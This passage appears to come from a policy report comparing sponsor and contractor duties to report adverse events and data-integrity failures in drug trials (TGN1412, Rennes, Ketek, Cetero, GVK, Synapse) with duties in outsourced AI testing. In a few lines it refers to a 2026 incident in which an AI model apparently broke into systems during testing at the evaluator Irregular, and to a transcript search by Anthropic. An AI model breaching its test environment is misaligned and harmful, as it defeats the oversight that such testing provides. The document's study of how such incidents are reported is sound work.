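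But only the principles are binding there. The provider's duty to report incidents and the sponsor's duty to oversee subcontractors are in the first annex, to which sponsors and investigators must only "have regard". MHRA expects trials that support an application to sell a drug to comply with the annexes. Even so, a sponsor that wants to be sure of hearing about incidents should put the reporting duty in its contract with the provider, so that it can enforce it.

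### The case for keeping the sponsor responsible

The argument for responsibility that no contract can remove has five steps:

1. The sponsor chooses the contractor, and decides how much to pay for the work and how closely to supervise it.
2. The sponsor holds data from every hospital, so it can recognise a danger that no single hospital could.
3. The sponsor profits if the drug succeeds.
4. Whoever controls a risk, is best placed to detect it and gains from taking it should answer for the consequences.
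5. Hiring a contractor doesn't change any of those facts about the sponsor, so it shouldn't end the sponsor's responsibility.

The sponsor's choice of contractor is a good reason to hold it responsible for hiring an incompetent firm or ignoring warning signs, but a weaker reason to blame a careful sponsor for fraud that the contractor skilfully concealed. A strict rule holds the sponsor responsible even then, and its defenders would have to argue that outsiders can rarely tell how careful a sponsor was.

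The data matter most for reporting. Three hospitals might each see one case of liver failure and attribute it to alcohol or another medicine, while the sponsor would see three cases among people taking the same drug. But if the sponsor outsources the whole study and the CRO runs the database, the CRO may see the pattern first, and the sponsor will see it only if it insists on seeing the data. ICH tells sponsors to collect and review safety information from across the trial, which helps ensure that they see such patterns even when a CRO runs the study.

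The sponsor's profit is mainly a reason to make it pay for harm. If a contract could remove its liability, a company could buy the cheapest testing, keep the gains from a successful drug and leave injured patients to claim against a contractor with few assets. But profiting from a drug doesn't mean the sponsor knows what happened, and it can be a motive to keep quiet. The argument from profit also fits universities and individual doctors badly, because they can be sponsors with the same legal duties but often have nothing to sell. For them, the rule has to rest on control and access to data.

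One objection to making the sponsor responsible for reporting is that it may know less about an event than anyone else involved. The investigator saw the patient and the CRO's doctors reviewed the case, while the sponsor may have read only a two-line summary.

The objection is right about who should report first, and drug rules already require the investigator to report to the sponsor. But that doesn't mean the sponsor should stop being responsible. A sponsor that must answer for a missing report has a reason to demand prompt information, while one that can transfer the whole duty may prefer not to know. Some European duties do have a weakness, because their deadlines run from the day the sponsor becomes aware of the problem. If a contractor doesn't tell its client about a problem, holding the client responsible won't be enough to produce a report, so the contractor needs its own enforceable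 duty to pass the information on.

A second worry is that two responsible parties may each do less than one would alone, because the CRO assumes that the sponsor will catch its mistakes and the sponsor assumes that the CRO is competent. The EU's rule for trials with several sponsors carries this risk. If the sponsors' contract doesn't specify who holds a given responsibility, all of them hold it. A patient can then hold any of them to it, but each may wait for another to send a report that is due.

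The European Union's lawmakers seem to have seen the problem, because they require co-sponsors to choose one sponsor to handle the authorisation procedure, one to answer questions from participants, investigators and authorities, and one to carry out any corrective measures. The same approach works between a sponsor and a CRO. If the CRO has to send the report and the sponsor has to check that it was sent, each has a separate job that it can fail to do. Care is more likely to slip when a contract says only that both firms are "jointly responsible for safety".

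This separation means that the sponsor pays for checks on work it has already paid someone else to do. A small company with one drug and few staff may not realistically be able to supervise a large CRO closely. The company can still be fully responsible in law, as a London clinical trial showed in 2006.

### TGN1412 and the insolvent sponsor

In March 2006 TeGenero, a small German company, tested its antibody TGN1412 in humans for the first time. It had hired the CRO Parexel, which ran the trial at its unit in Northwick Park Hospital. Six healthy men received the drug. Within hours all six had a severe immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived, some with lasting injuries. A few months later TeGenero filed for insolvency.

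The event was impossible to overlook, and it was clear who the sponsor was. The 2005 directive already kept sponsors responsible for work they had delegated. The UK made this explicit in its own regulations on 29 August 2006, more than five months after the trial. By then, the sponsor the injured men would have looked to under this rule was already insolvent.

The American model would not have solved the problem either. It makes a CRO answerable to the regulator for duties it accepted and failed to perform, but the official investigation concluded that the most likely cause was an unpredicted effect of the drug rather than a mistake in making or administering it. If a CRO performed its duties properly, the regulator has no breach to punish. Regulatory action also doesn't pay for anyone's medical care.

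EU law now deals with this by requiring cover in advance. Under Article 76, member states must have insurance, guarantees or similar arrangements to compensate participants harmed in a trial, and sponsors and investigators must use them. The cover has to suit the nature and extent of the risk. That risk is hard to judge for a drug that no human has taken, and an insurer that underestimates it may set a limit too low to cover several catastrophic injuries at once. The UK keeps its own insurance requirement, while ICH leaves compensation to national law.

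Lawmakers could also make the CRO a guarantor, liable whenever its client cannot pay. This would better protect injured participants, and CROs would check a sponsor's finances more carefully before accepting a dangerous trial. But a CRO that had done nothing wrong would have to pay for harm caused by a drug it did not design and would not profit from selling. Some CROs would refuse small companies or charge them much more. Compulsory insurance fits the argument for sponsor responsibility better, because the sponsor that chose to run the trial bears the cost.

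Insurance does not ensure that safety reporting continues, though, and an insolvent company may have no staff left to follow up on injured participants or answer a regulator's questions. Under European Union rules, whoever takes over ownership of a trial's master file must also preserve it, normally until 25 years after the trial ends. A sponsor and a CRO could make a similar arrangement for safety reporting by naming in their contract who will continue it if the sponsor becomes insolvent, and which reserved funds will pay for it.

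## Adverse events: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

The sponsor is responsible for safety reports but relies on others to tell it what happened to the patients, so drug regulations divide the work according to what each party can see. The investigator, who treats the patient, reports every serious adverse event to the sponsor almost immediately. The sponsor, which has data from the whole trial, identifies the events that the drug may have caused and that it did not predict in its documents, and must report them to the regulator within 7 or 15 days.

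### From the hospital to the sponsor

In the United States, section 312.64 of the federal regulations, reproduced in LegalFix's *Investigator reports*, requires the investigator to tell the sponsor immediately about serious adverse events, even those that the protocol or the investigator's brochure already mentions. It doesn't set a limit in hours. In the European Union, Article 41 of the clinical trials regulation, in the chapter *Safety Reporting in the Context of a Clinical Trial*, requires the investigator to report without undue delay and within 24 hours of learning of the event, unless the protocol exempts that kind of event from immediate reporting.

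Whether an event is serious depends on what happened to the patient, so a very unpleasant symptom may not qualify. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US section on safety reports for investigational new drugs (INDs), defines serious events as those that involve death, danger to life, hospital care, lasting disability or birth defects. Doctors can add other events that might need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, such as convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay. An event also counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it is, even if the other disagrees. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was actually at risk of death. A mild reaction does not count just because a more severe form could have been fatal.

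Under the EU rules, an investigator can stop actively looking for adverse events once a patient's part in the trial is over. If the investigator later learns of a serious adverse event and the drug is a suspected cause, they must still report it.

### Why the investigator need not settle the cause

US investigators used to have more discretion. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* required them to promptly report any effect they could reasonably regard as caused, or probably caused, by the drug, and to do so immediately if the effect was "alarming". Under that wording, a doctor who attributed a patient's heart attack to age and smoking did not have to report it.

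In 2010, the FDA issued a new rule that leaves the sponsor to judge whether a drug caused an adverse event. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that the rule does this because an investigator can rarely attribute an event to a drug from a single case, and often can't see the full safety data in time.

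Suppose half of the 600 patients in the blood-pressure trial take the drug and half take a placebo. Nine patients on the drug have heart attacks, compared with three on the placebo, and each of the 12 is at a different hospital. Heart attacks are common among people with high blood pressure, so each doctor can reasonably attribute the case to the patient's existing illness. Someone can see the difference only by comparing the number of cases in each group, which requires the doctors to report even the heart attacks they think are unrelated to the drug.

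The investigator's opinion on the cause therefore does not affect whether the sponsor hears about the event. Under an annex to the European Union's regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's assessment. If the investigator suspects the drug and the sponsor disagrees, the report must include both opinions. Under the American rule, the sponsor should report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence of a causal link, so an investigator's suspicion alone is not enough.

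A sponsor has a commercial reason to conclude that its drug did not cause an event, and the European rule prevents it from suppressing a doctor's suspicion. But a doctor who has seen one case may suspect the drug only because the patient was taking it, and the sponsor must still report the event if it was serious and unexpected.

Under the US regulation, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, and the sponsor may expressly deny that it did. This protection suits a system in which sponsors must report before anyone knows whether the drug was responsible, because a company that had to admit fault in its first report would want its lawyers to finish investigating before it sent anything.

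### What the sponsor has to decide

Medical staff at the sponsor, or at a CRO working for it, must decide whether the drug may have caused the event and whether the event was unexpected. If they answer yes to both, European law calls the event a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR), and the sponsor must report it quickly.

The American test for causation is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event, which eCFR defines as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. The regulation gives three examples. One case is enough if the event is rare and known to be strongly associated with drugs, as liver injury is. One or more cases may be enough if the event is otherwise uncommon among the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. For common events such as the heart attacks, the sponsor needs an analysis showing that they occur more often in the group taking the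 drug. The single case of liver failure in the imagined trial would therefore justify a report, but a single heart attack normally would not.

An event is unexpected if the investigator's brochure does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected. An event that similar drugs are known to cause is also unexpected unless the brochure names it as a risk of the drug being tested.

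Since the sponsor writes the list of expected reactions, it could try to report less by making the list longer. The European Commission's Q&A on the regulation describes several limits. A reaction seen only once usually doesn't qualify for the list. Broad terms such as "infections" are not acceptable. The sponsor can use a revised list only after the authorities have approved it, and must judge earlier events by the version in force when they happened. For a drug not yet approved for sale, the list should never include fatal reactions, so the sponsor must treat even a second death from the same cause as unexpected. A listed reaction becomes reportable if it is more frequent than the list states.

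Many trials are blinded, meaning patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. To establish whether an event could be a reaction to the drug, the sponsor finds out what that patient received. Under the EU rules, the people running the trial and analysing its results must stay blinded. In a trial that uses deaths to measure whether a drug works, finding out what every patient who died had received could ruin the results. The protocol can therefore exempt such events from routine unblinding and rapid reporting. The US rules have a similar exception, but it doesn't cover a death when the evidence clearly suggests the drug caused it, such as one from a severe allergic reaction.

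The duty to report also extends beyond the trial in which the event occurred. A US sponsor must report findings from other studies, including animal tests and studies by other organisations, if they suggest a significant risk to people. An EU sponsor must report SUSARs from its trials elsewhere in the world if they involve the same active substance. For example, a company testing a drug in France must also report a fatal SUSAR from its Brazilian trial of the same drug.

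### Seven or fifteen days

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator tells the sponsor about a serious adverse event | Immediately | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Sponsor reports a fatal or life-threatening unexpected suspected reaction | To the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information | To the EU database within 7 days of becoming aware |
| Sponsor reports any other serious unexpected suspected reaction | To the FDA and all investigators within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies | To the EU database within 15 days of becoming aware |
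| Sponsor completes an early report | As soon as more information is available | Within 8 more days, if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening |

In both systems, these periods are maximums counted in calendar days. The urgent reports and the American 15-day reports are due "as soon as possible" within them. If a reaction that at first seemed less dangerous becomes life-threatening, an EU sponsor has seven days from learning of the change to report it.

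Sponsors can meet the European deadline because the system accepts an incomplete first report. That report needs only identifiers for the trial, a coded reference to the patient, an identifiable source, the reaction, the suspected drug and an opinion on the cause. The sponsor can add the rest later, and important new information starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report. The early warning that AISI could have sent OpenAI in July 2026 would likewise have been an incomplete first report, with details to follow.

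The recipients differ too. EU reports go to a database run by the European Medicines Agency, which passes them to the member states concerned. An ethics committee helps to assess them only if national law provides for it. In the United States, the seven-day deadline applies only to reports to the FDA. The sponsor has up to 15 days to report to investigators at other hospitals, so they could learn of a death more than a week after the FDA does, even though they are still giving patients the drug. The sponsor can warn them sooner, and the requirement to report "as soon as possible" suggests that it should.

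### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline runs from a starting date, or awareness date, and the American rule has two. For fatal and life-threatening reactions, the seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information. For other reactions, the 15 days start when the sponsor *determines* that the information qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that takes three weeks to decide could therefore report five weeks after it first heard of the event and still meet the 15-day limit. It would have to defend the three weeks, because the regulation also requires sponsors to review safety information promptly, but the regulation sets no fixed time limit for that review.

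Even the FDA's own material is inconsistent about when the clock starts. A summary on its website says the 15 days run from the sponsor's initial receipt of the information. In an informal LinkedIn poll described in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2023), 67% of respondents said the US clock starts on the day the investigator or hospital becomes aware, and 25% said the day the CRO or sponsor does. The poll can't show how companies behave, but the most popular answer is earlier than either date in the regulation. A company that uses it will rarely be late but will have less time to investigate.

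Outsourcing raises the question of whose awareness of an adverse event starts the reporting period. In EU trials, the period starts when "the sponsor" has received the minimum information. The annex to the regulation does not cover cases where a CRO that runs the sponsor's safety desk has the report but has not forwarded it. A sponsor could read the wording narrowly and argue that it had received nothing until the CRO forwarded the report.

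European rules exclude that argument for medicines already on sale. Under an earlier version of Module VI of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, the reporting period starts when the minimum information reaches any of the company's personnel, "including medical representatives and contractors". Weekends and public holidays count towards the deadline. The agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, keeps the principle. It expressly includes service providers acting for the company and advises them to pass information on quickly, because the company stays responsible for meeting the deadline. Neither guideline governs clinical trials, but a sponsor and a CRO could put the same rule in their contract.

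European data-protection law takes the opposite approach. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, such as theft by a hacker. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. A processor, a contractor that handles data for the controller, must tell the controller without undue delay. *Guidelines 9/2022*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats the controller as aware once the processor has informed it. The authorities' 2017 draft guidelines had proposed a stricter rule, under which the controller would count as aware as soon as the processor was, but they dropped it from the final version.

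The table shows how much the choice of starting date matters, using the example of a contractor that receives all the information needed for a report on Monday 1 June 2026. It applies the drug rules' 15 days to both approaches so that only the starting date differs.

| Whose knowledge starts the clock | Deadline if the contractor tells its client on 12 June | Deadline if it tells its client on 20 June |
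|---|---|---|
| The contractor's, as in the GVP guideline | 16 June | 16 June, already missed |
| The client's, as in the data-protection guidelines | 27 June | 5 July |

Under the GDPR's actual 72-hour limit, a client that heard on 12 June would have until 15 June, a day earlier than under the drug rule. A short reporting period can therefore make up for a late start, but the deadline still moves a day later for every day the contractor waits to tell the client.

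If the rules treat a contractor's knowledge as the client's, the client has good reason to demand reports within a day, test the contractor's reporting line and avoid contractors that answer slowly. This is somewhat unfair, because a client can miss a deadline before it knows there is anything to report, even if the contractor deliberately hid the event. A regulator can allow for that when it sets a penalty.

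Starting the reporting deadline only when the client learns of an incident is fairer to the client and gives it the full period to investigate. It also rewards a client for not asking, because the contractor's delay doesn't count against the client. A company that would rather not report therefore has little reason to tighten its contracts. The GDPR limits this problem by requiring the processor to notify its client of a breach and allowing authorities to fine a processor that doesn't, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Without a similar penalty for AI testing contractors, whether they told their clients about incidents would depend largely on goodwill.

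The choice would have made little difference to the OpenAI incident at Irregular in 2026. Irregular passed on the news within two days, so OpenAI's deadline would have moved by two days at most. Neither approach helps much if nobody at either company notices the event. This is less likely in drug trials, where patients feel ill and doctors examine them, than in AI testing, where a break-in may be recorded only in a transcript that nobody reads.

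### The Rennes trial of January 2016

A French trial showed how much a few days, or even a few hours, can matter. The Portuguese drug company Bial sponsored the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a possible treatment for pain and other conditions. It hired the CRO Biotrial, which ran the trial at its own centre in Rennes. Biotrial's doctors gave the drug and watched the volunteers, so the firm acted as both CRO and investigator.

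On 6 January 2016, eight healthy volunteers began taking daily doses. Six took 50 mg of the drug and two took a placebo. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of the six fell ill and went to Rennes University Hospital. At about eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the remaining volunteers their sixth dose. The hospitalised man's condition worsened, and Biotrial stopped dosing later that day. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, learned of the case on 14 January. The man died on 17 January. Four of the other five volunteers on the drug also developed neurological symptoms.

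France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, published its final report that May and found three major failings:

- Biotrial had not asked enough about the sick man's condition before giving the next dose.
- It had not properly told the other volunteers what had happened, so they could not reconsider whether to continue.
- Biotrial and Bial had told the regulator too late.

Biotrial disputed that it had broken the rules, and it had an argument under the ordinary deadline. ANSM heard four days after the man went to hospital, within the seven days allowed for a life-threatening reaction. But the EU directive then in force also required a sponsor to tell the authorities "forthwith" about a new event likely to affect participants' safety and any urgent measures taken in response. Stopping the trial was such a measure, and on that basis three days was too long to wait before reporting it.

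Current EU law would give the companies a somewhat stronger case. Article 54 of the clinical trials regulation requires sponsors to report urgent safety measures without undue delay, and within seven days of taking them. For a trial stopped on 11 January, the deadline would be 18 January, a day after the man's death. An inspector could still find that a notice on 14 January was unduly delayed, but would have to explain why, and the sponsor could reply that it had met the seven-day deadline. Adding a time limit to a duty to report immediately can weaken that duty if companies start to treat the last permitted day as the due date.

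A faster report to ANSM would not have prevented the sixth dose, because Biotrial gave it about 12 hours after the man fell ill. Someone needed to telephone the hospital that night or hold back the dose until they knew more. Waiting was justified even though one volunteer's illness might have been a coincidence, because delaying the trial would have done less harm than exposing five more people to a possible poison.

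Early notification would have been more useful to people outside the trial. The drug blocks the enzyme FAAH, and other companies were testing drugs that act on the same enzyme. One of them, Janssen, suspended its trials as a precaution after news of the accident. Participants in such trials depend on the regulator to pass on a warning from a competing sponsor, which it cannot do until that sponsor reports the problem.

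### Too many reports

Sponsors have good reason to report a reaction whenever they are unsure, because failing to report a dangerous one risks a penalty and a scandal, while sending an unnecessary report risks almost nothing. The guideline for medicines already on sale requires this caution in one respect, since companies that can't decide whether a reaction is unexpected must treat it as unexpected.

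The FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 rapid safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA examined a random sample of 160 reports from commercial trials and judged only 22 of them (14%) to be informative about the drug's risks.

This was a small sample from one office, and cancer trials are probably harder to judge than most because patients are often gravely ill before they take the drug, so serious events are frequent and their cause is difficult to establish. The reviewers also worked for the agency that wanted fewer reports. Still, the share would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Sponsors send these reports to investigators as well as to the FDA, so a busy doctor may receive many from hospitals around the world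 and miss an important one.

The FDA's 2010 rule was meant to stop sponsors from reporting events without evidence that the drug caused them. It moved the judgement about cause to the sponsor. But companies that run trials in both the US and Europe must also follow the European rule against downgrading a doctor's suspicion that the drug was the cause. Their simplest policy may be to send every suspected case to both regulators, even though the FDA doesn't want the ones without evidence.

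The FDA has responded mainly by asking sponsors to do more analysis before they report. In draft guidance from December 2015, shortly before the audit appeared in print, it recommended that sponsors with several studies set up a safety assessment committee. The committee would compare how often events occurred in each treatment group across those studies, using planned unblinding and thresholds for deciding when a difference was worth reporting. Ten years later the agency issued two final guidance documents on safety reporting, one for sponsors and one for investigators. According to WCG, a company that provides services for clinical trials, the investigators' version still requires doctors to report every serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not they think the drug caused it.

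Having the sponsor filter adverse events makes sense because only the sponsor has enough data to do it well, but it gives an interested party control over what the regulator sees. The EU partly compensates for this through Article 43, which requires the sponsor to submit a yearly safety report on each drug it is testing. According to the European Commission's answers, the report includes a table that adds up the serious adverse events. An assessor can check the table for a pattern that the sponsor decided not to report, although the pattern may be up to a year old by then.

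AI tests could produce far more false alarms than drug trials. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts flagged millions of transcripts but uncovered no further incidents of similar severity. If an evaluator forwarded every such flag to a regulator, the serious cases would be hard to find. But the developer needs to hear about more than confirmed break-ins, because it may have seen the same model behave oddly in other tests and needs the evaluator's isolated cases to recognise a pattern.

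## Data integrity: who must say that results cannot be trusted

A data integrity failure is a defect or fraud that makes test results unreliable. When a hospital running a drug trial invents its readings, nobody there falls ill as a result, and the sponsor receives figures that look normal. Any harm comes later, when doctors prescribe a drug that doesn't work or has a risk the trial missed.

When data are unreliable but no patient is sick, nothing obvious prompts a report. The person who knows most about the problem may also have caused it and may hold the records that would prove it. Unlike a case of liver failure, which occurs in one trial, falsification by a laboratory may affect all its clients, just as the faulty test environment at Irregular affected four AI developers.

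### A clinic with 407 patients

In 2001 the drug company Aventis wanted US approval for Ketek, an antibiotic for respiratory infections. The FDA feared that the drug could damage the liver and asked for more safety information, so Aventis sponsored Study 3014, in which more than 1,800 doctors treated about 24,000 patients. Aventis hired PPD, a contract research organisation (CRO), to monitor the doctors, and paid each doctor $400 for every patient enrolled.

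Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, more than any other investigator, although the protocol recommended no more than 50 per site. Ann Marie Cisneros, who inspected the clinic for PPD, testified at a congressional hearing that she had calculated this to be about 1% of the town's adults, while another clinic there had enrolled 12 people (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008).

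There were many other signs of trouble. The clinic had enrolled patients minutes apart, sometimes when it was closed. No patient had dropped out. Every consent form Cisneros reviewed had a discrepancy, and one looked forged. PPD noticed that many patients' blood results were suspiciously alike, which suggested the clinic had split one person's blood into several samples and labelled them as coming from different patients.

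### Who heard about the Ketek fraud

Aventis had an early warning from its own auditor, who visited the clinic in January 2002 expecting about 100 patients and found about 360. He spent the visit checking consent forms and left uneasy. He asked for closer monitoring, but enrolment in the whole study ended within days.

Cisneros visited in February. She was worried enough about patients' safety to telephone Copernicus, the company that served as the study's ethics committee, which monitors didn't normally do. Copernicus did nothing in response, by both its account and hers. An employee wrote a note of the call but apparently never passed it on, and Copernicus said it first opened the note in January 2008, while preparing to meet congressional staff. Cisneros remembered speaking to the company's president, who preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. The president denied taking the call.

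PPD described its concerns to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March 2002. Aventis asked a statistician to examine the blood results and enrolment times, and he found no conclusive evidence of fraud. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator who later worked on the case, testified that the statistician did not know what fraud looked like. Aventis dealt with the faulty paperwork by retraining the doctor and having her sign explanatory notes, but the inquiry no longer covered the suspected forgery. Copernicus received 83 of the notes three months after the clinic had finished its part in the study, and did not review them.

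On 23 July 2002 Aventis submitted the study to the FDA, including the clinic's data. Neither Aventis, PPD nor Copernicus had told the agency about their concerns. The FDA discovered the fraud through a routine inspection of the clinic and opened a criminal investigation that October.

### Why nobody called the FDA

PPD's contract required it to tell Aventis about investigators who broke the study's rules, while Aventis handled communication with regulators. PPD did so, and Loveland described its warnings as loud, bright and repetitive. PPD's chief executive, Fred Eshelman, said the company had no authority to report the doctor to the FDA. But when a congressman asked whether the contract had prevented PPD from doing so, he cited only the confidentiality terms and Aventis's control of regulatory communication, and conceded that PPD could still have contacted the agency.

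Aventis required too much certainty before acting. Its study director told Loveland that the company would submit the data unless it had reasonable proof of fraud. Aventis investigated whether the doctor was guilty, concluded that she was "sloppy", and treated that as a reason to keep her results. Loveland objected that the FDA needs reliable data, and that carelessness can make data as unreliable as fraud does.

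Paul Chew, a research executive at Sanofi-Aventis, the company formed when Sanofi bought Aventis, had not been involved in the study but defended the submission as an act of good faith. He pointed out that staff had made more than 165 telephone calls about the clinic and that criminal investigators have powers a sponsor lacks. This is a fair explanation of why Aventis did not prove fraud. Most of the patients existed, but many didn't know they were in a trial, and Aventis did not interview them. His defence is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the doubts, because Aventis could have submitted the data with a warning that its own contractor doubted them. Chew said he wished the company had called the FDA.

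The law did not clearly require a call. Loveland testified that he "couldn't find an absolute written statutory obligation" to report such concerns. Under section 312.56 of the US regulations, a sponsor must either make a non-compliant investigator comply or end the investigator's participation, and it must notify the FDA only if it ends their participation. A sponsor that retrains a suspect doctor and keeps the data therefore doesn't have to notify the FDA under that section, even though the FDA needs a warning more about data it will receive than about data the sponsor has discarded.

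Other companies needed the warning too. While the FDA was investigating Kirkman-Campbell, she was also working on a migraine study for GlaxoSmithKline. Cisneros had alerted a contact there, but as far as she knew, an audit found nothing wrong. FDA investigators later identified fraud after reading three or four patient records. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled some of the same drug company sales representatives in both studies. Aventis itself had her treating patients in an insulin trial, because the team that recruited her did not know about the problems in the Ketek study.

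### What the FDA did with what it knew

The FDA also kept the fraud from the committee of outside advisers it asked in January 2003 whether to approve Ketek, and the committee recommended approval. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*, a congressional investigation later exposed the omission. David Ross, who had been the FDA's primary reviewer of the drug's safety, made the same criticism in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007.

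Robert West, the agent who investigated the clinic, urged FDA officials in July 2003 to inspect all of the roughly 70 sites with more than 100 patients, but the agency inspected eight. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal FDA memorandum of 25 March 2004 that found "multiple instances of fraud" in Study 3014 and concluded that the agency could not be confident in the data from any site. The FDA approved Ketek a week later.

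FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* reports that the FDA commissioner defended the approval of Ketek by testifying that the agency had already discounted the study's results. Instead, it relied partly on reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale. Such reports are a poor substitute for a trial, because doctors report only a fraction of side effects. In Ross's view, the data needed to show the drug was safe were "just not there".

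In January 2006 a medical journal published three cases of liver damage in patients who had taken Ketek, and a year later the FDA withdrew its approval for two of the drug's three uses. Study 3014 was meant to help measure such risks before approval. The fraud did not cause the injuries, but the study's failure left doctors and regulators with less evidence than they should have had.

Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Outsourcing-Pharma's *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (2007) reports that she also had to pay a $557,251 fine and reimburse Aventis $925,774. The court treated Aventis, the sponsor, as a victim. Cisneros disputed this, telling Congress, "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it."

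The FDA did not open an investigation of Aventis until March 2006. Loveland believed the company should have known about the fraud, but he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did. Federal prosecutors declined the case because they thought a conviction was unlikely when the FDA had approved Ketek without relying on the study. In October 2007, more than five years after the submission, the FDA sent the company a warning letter that criticised its monitoring and its failure to investigate the allegations properly.

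Loveland would have liked to use a law that makes it an offence to give the FDA a materially false report about a medical device, whether or not the company knew it was false. No equivalent law covered drugs. An equivalent offence for drugs would give sponsors a reason to examine doubtful data more closely, whereas under a law that punishes only knowing deception, a company can benefit from not finding out that its data are false.

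### Cetero Research and the absent technicians

In the Ketek case one doctor deceived at least two sponsors. A laboratory can deceive sponsors on a much larger scale. Cetero Research, a CRO, had a laboratory in Houston that measured drug levels in blood, often for companies developing generic medicines. A company usually has to run a bioequivalence study to get a generic approved. Healthy volunteers take the generic and the original, and a laboratory checks that similar amounts reach the blood. The regulator and the company have to trust the laboratory's figures, because neither can tell from a finished table whether a technician really processed the samples.

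In 2009 a Cetero employee complained that staff were falsifying records. The company investigated and hired outside auditors, and the FDA inspected the laboratory in 2010. The FDA found at least 1,900 occasions between April 2005 and June 2009 when the technician named in the records had not been in the building. It also found that staff had manipulated preliminary equipment runs to help results meet the acceptance criteria. Their records were too poor for anyone to tell how often they had done this.

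Cetero maintained that the false entries did not affect the measurements. That could have been true of many of them, because a sample processed on Tuesday gives the same reading even if the record says Sunday. But a client could not tell which entries were harmless, because staff had falsified the records it would have used to check.

The FDA concluded that it could not rely on the laboratory's work from April 2005 to June 2010. In July 2011 it told drug companies to identify which of their applications used that work, and either repeat the studies or have another laboratory remeasure the stored samples. Remeasuring is cheaper, but it works only if enough blood remains and the drug in it has not broken down. The FDA said it knew of no safety problem with the affected drugs. It left them on sale during the retesting and did not publish their names.

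About two years passed between the employee's complaint and the FDA's general warning. In that time, companies could have been making decisions based on results that Cetero knew were in question. An early notice would have had to be vague, because neither Cetero nor the FDA yet knew how many studies were affected, but it could still have let clients keep their remaining samples and hold back new applications. Cetero filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, which left clients with little chance of making it pay for the retests.

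### GVK Biosciences and the copied heart tracings

French inspectors visited the Hyderabad site of the Indian CRO GVK Biosciences in May 2014. They examined nine bioequivalence studies and found manipulated electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) in all nine. Staff had presented one volunteer's tracings as those of others. The practice had gone on for at least five years and involved several employees.

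The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reviewed more than 1,000 medicines authorised on the basis of studies conducted at the site. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them, counting each strength and form of a drug separately. Other studies provided enough evidence to keep more than 300 on the market. The European Commission made the suspensions binding across the EU from August 2015, although national authorities could delay them for medicines that patients could not do without.

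GVK had a serious objection. The heart tracings checked the volunteers' health, but the evidence that a generic matched the original drug came from blood measurements. The inspectors had not shown that any of these measurements were false, and the EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. India's government considered the suspensions so unfair that it postponed trade talks with the EU.

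The EMA reasoned that staff who had falsified one kind of record for years could not be trusted with the others. That is a reasonable inference about a site but a weak one about any particular medicine, so the agency let each company keep its authorisation if it had evidence from elsewhere. In effect, companies had to show that their products were equivalent, and regulators did not have to show that each study was false. This was hard on a company that had done nothing wrong, but the company had chosen the contractor and, unlike patients, could order a new study.

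Inspectors uncovered the manipulation, not GVK or any of its clients. A client that audited only its own study would have had little chance of noticing the copying, which was easiest to see by comparing many volunteers' tracings side by side. Clients could not compare their files with those of their competitors, so only the contractor and the regulators had access to the whole pattern.

### Synapse Labs and tracing every product

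By 2023, regulators were treating this kind of search as routine. Spanish inspectors found irregularities in study data, poor documentation and weak computer system controls at Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India. In July 2023 the EMA began reviewing the medicines that depended on the company's studies. In December it recommended suspending the authorisations of those without adequate supporting evidence, and it confirmed the recommendation in March 2024 after some companies appealed.

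The review covered hundreds of generic medicines, including some still awaiting approval. Most of their makers could not supply alternative evidence. National authorities could again postpone a suspension if a medicine was critically important.

In June 2024 the FDA told companies that it would no longer accept Synapse's studies and that they would have to repeat them elsewhere. Both agencies considered the data unusable, but the FDA chose a milder remedy than the EMA for generics already on the US market. It left them approved and changed their rating to show that it no longer considered them proven equivalents of the original, so pharmacists should not automatically substitute them.

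A regulator can trace affected products in this way only if it has a record of which contractor performed each study. Drug applications contain that information, so an authority can search its files for a laboratory's name. But if an AI evaluator found an error in the software it used to score dangerous abilities, the list of affected models would probably exist only in the evaluator's client records, so a regulator or customer would have to ask the evaluator which safety claims depended on the faulty scores.

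### Seven days under Article 52

Article 52 of the EU's clinical trials regulation now covers many of these failures. It requires the sponsor to notify the member states concerned of a serious breach of the regulation or the protocol, without undue delay and within seven days of becoming aware of it. A breach is serious if it is likely to significantly affect the safety and rights of participants or "the reliability and robustness of the data". The United Kingdom has had a similar duty since 2006.

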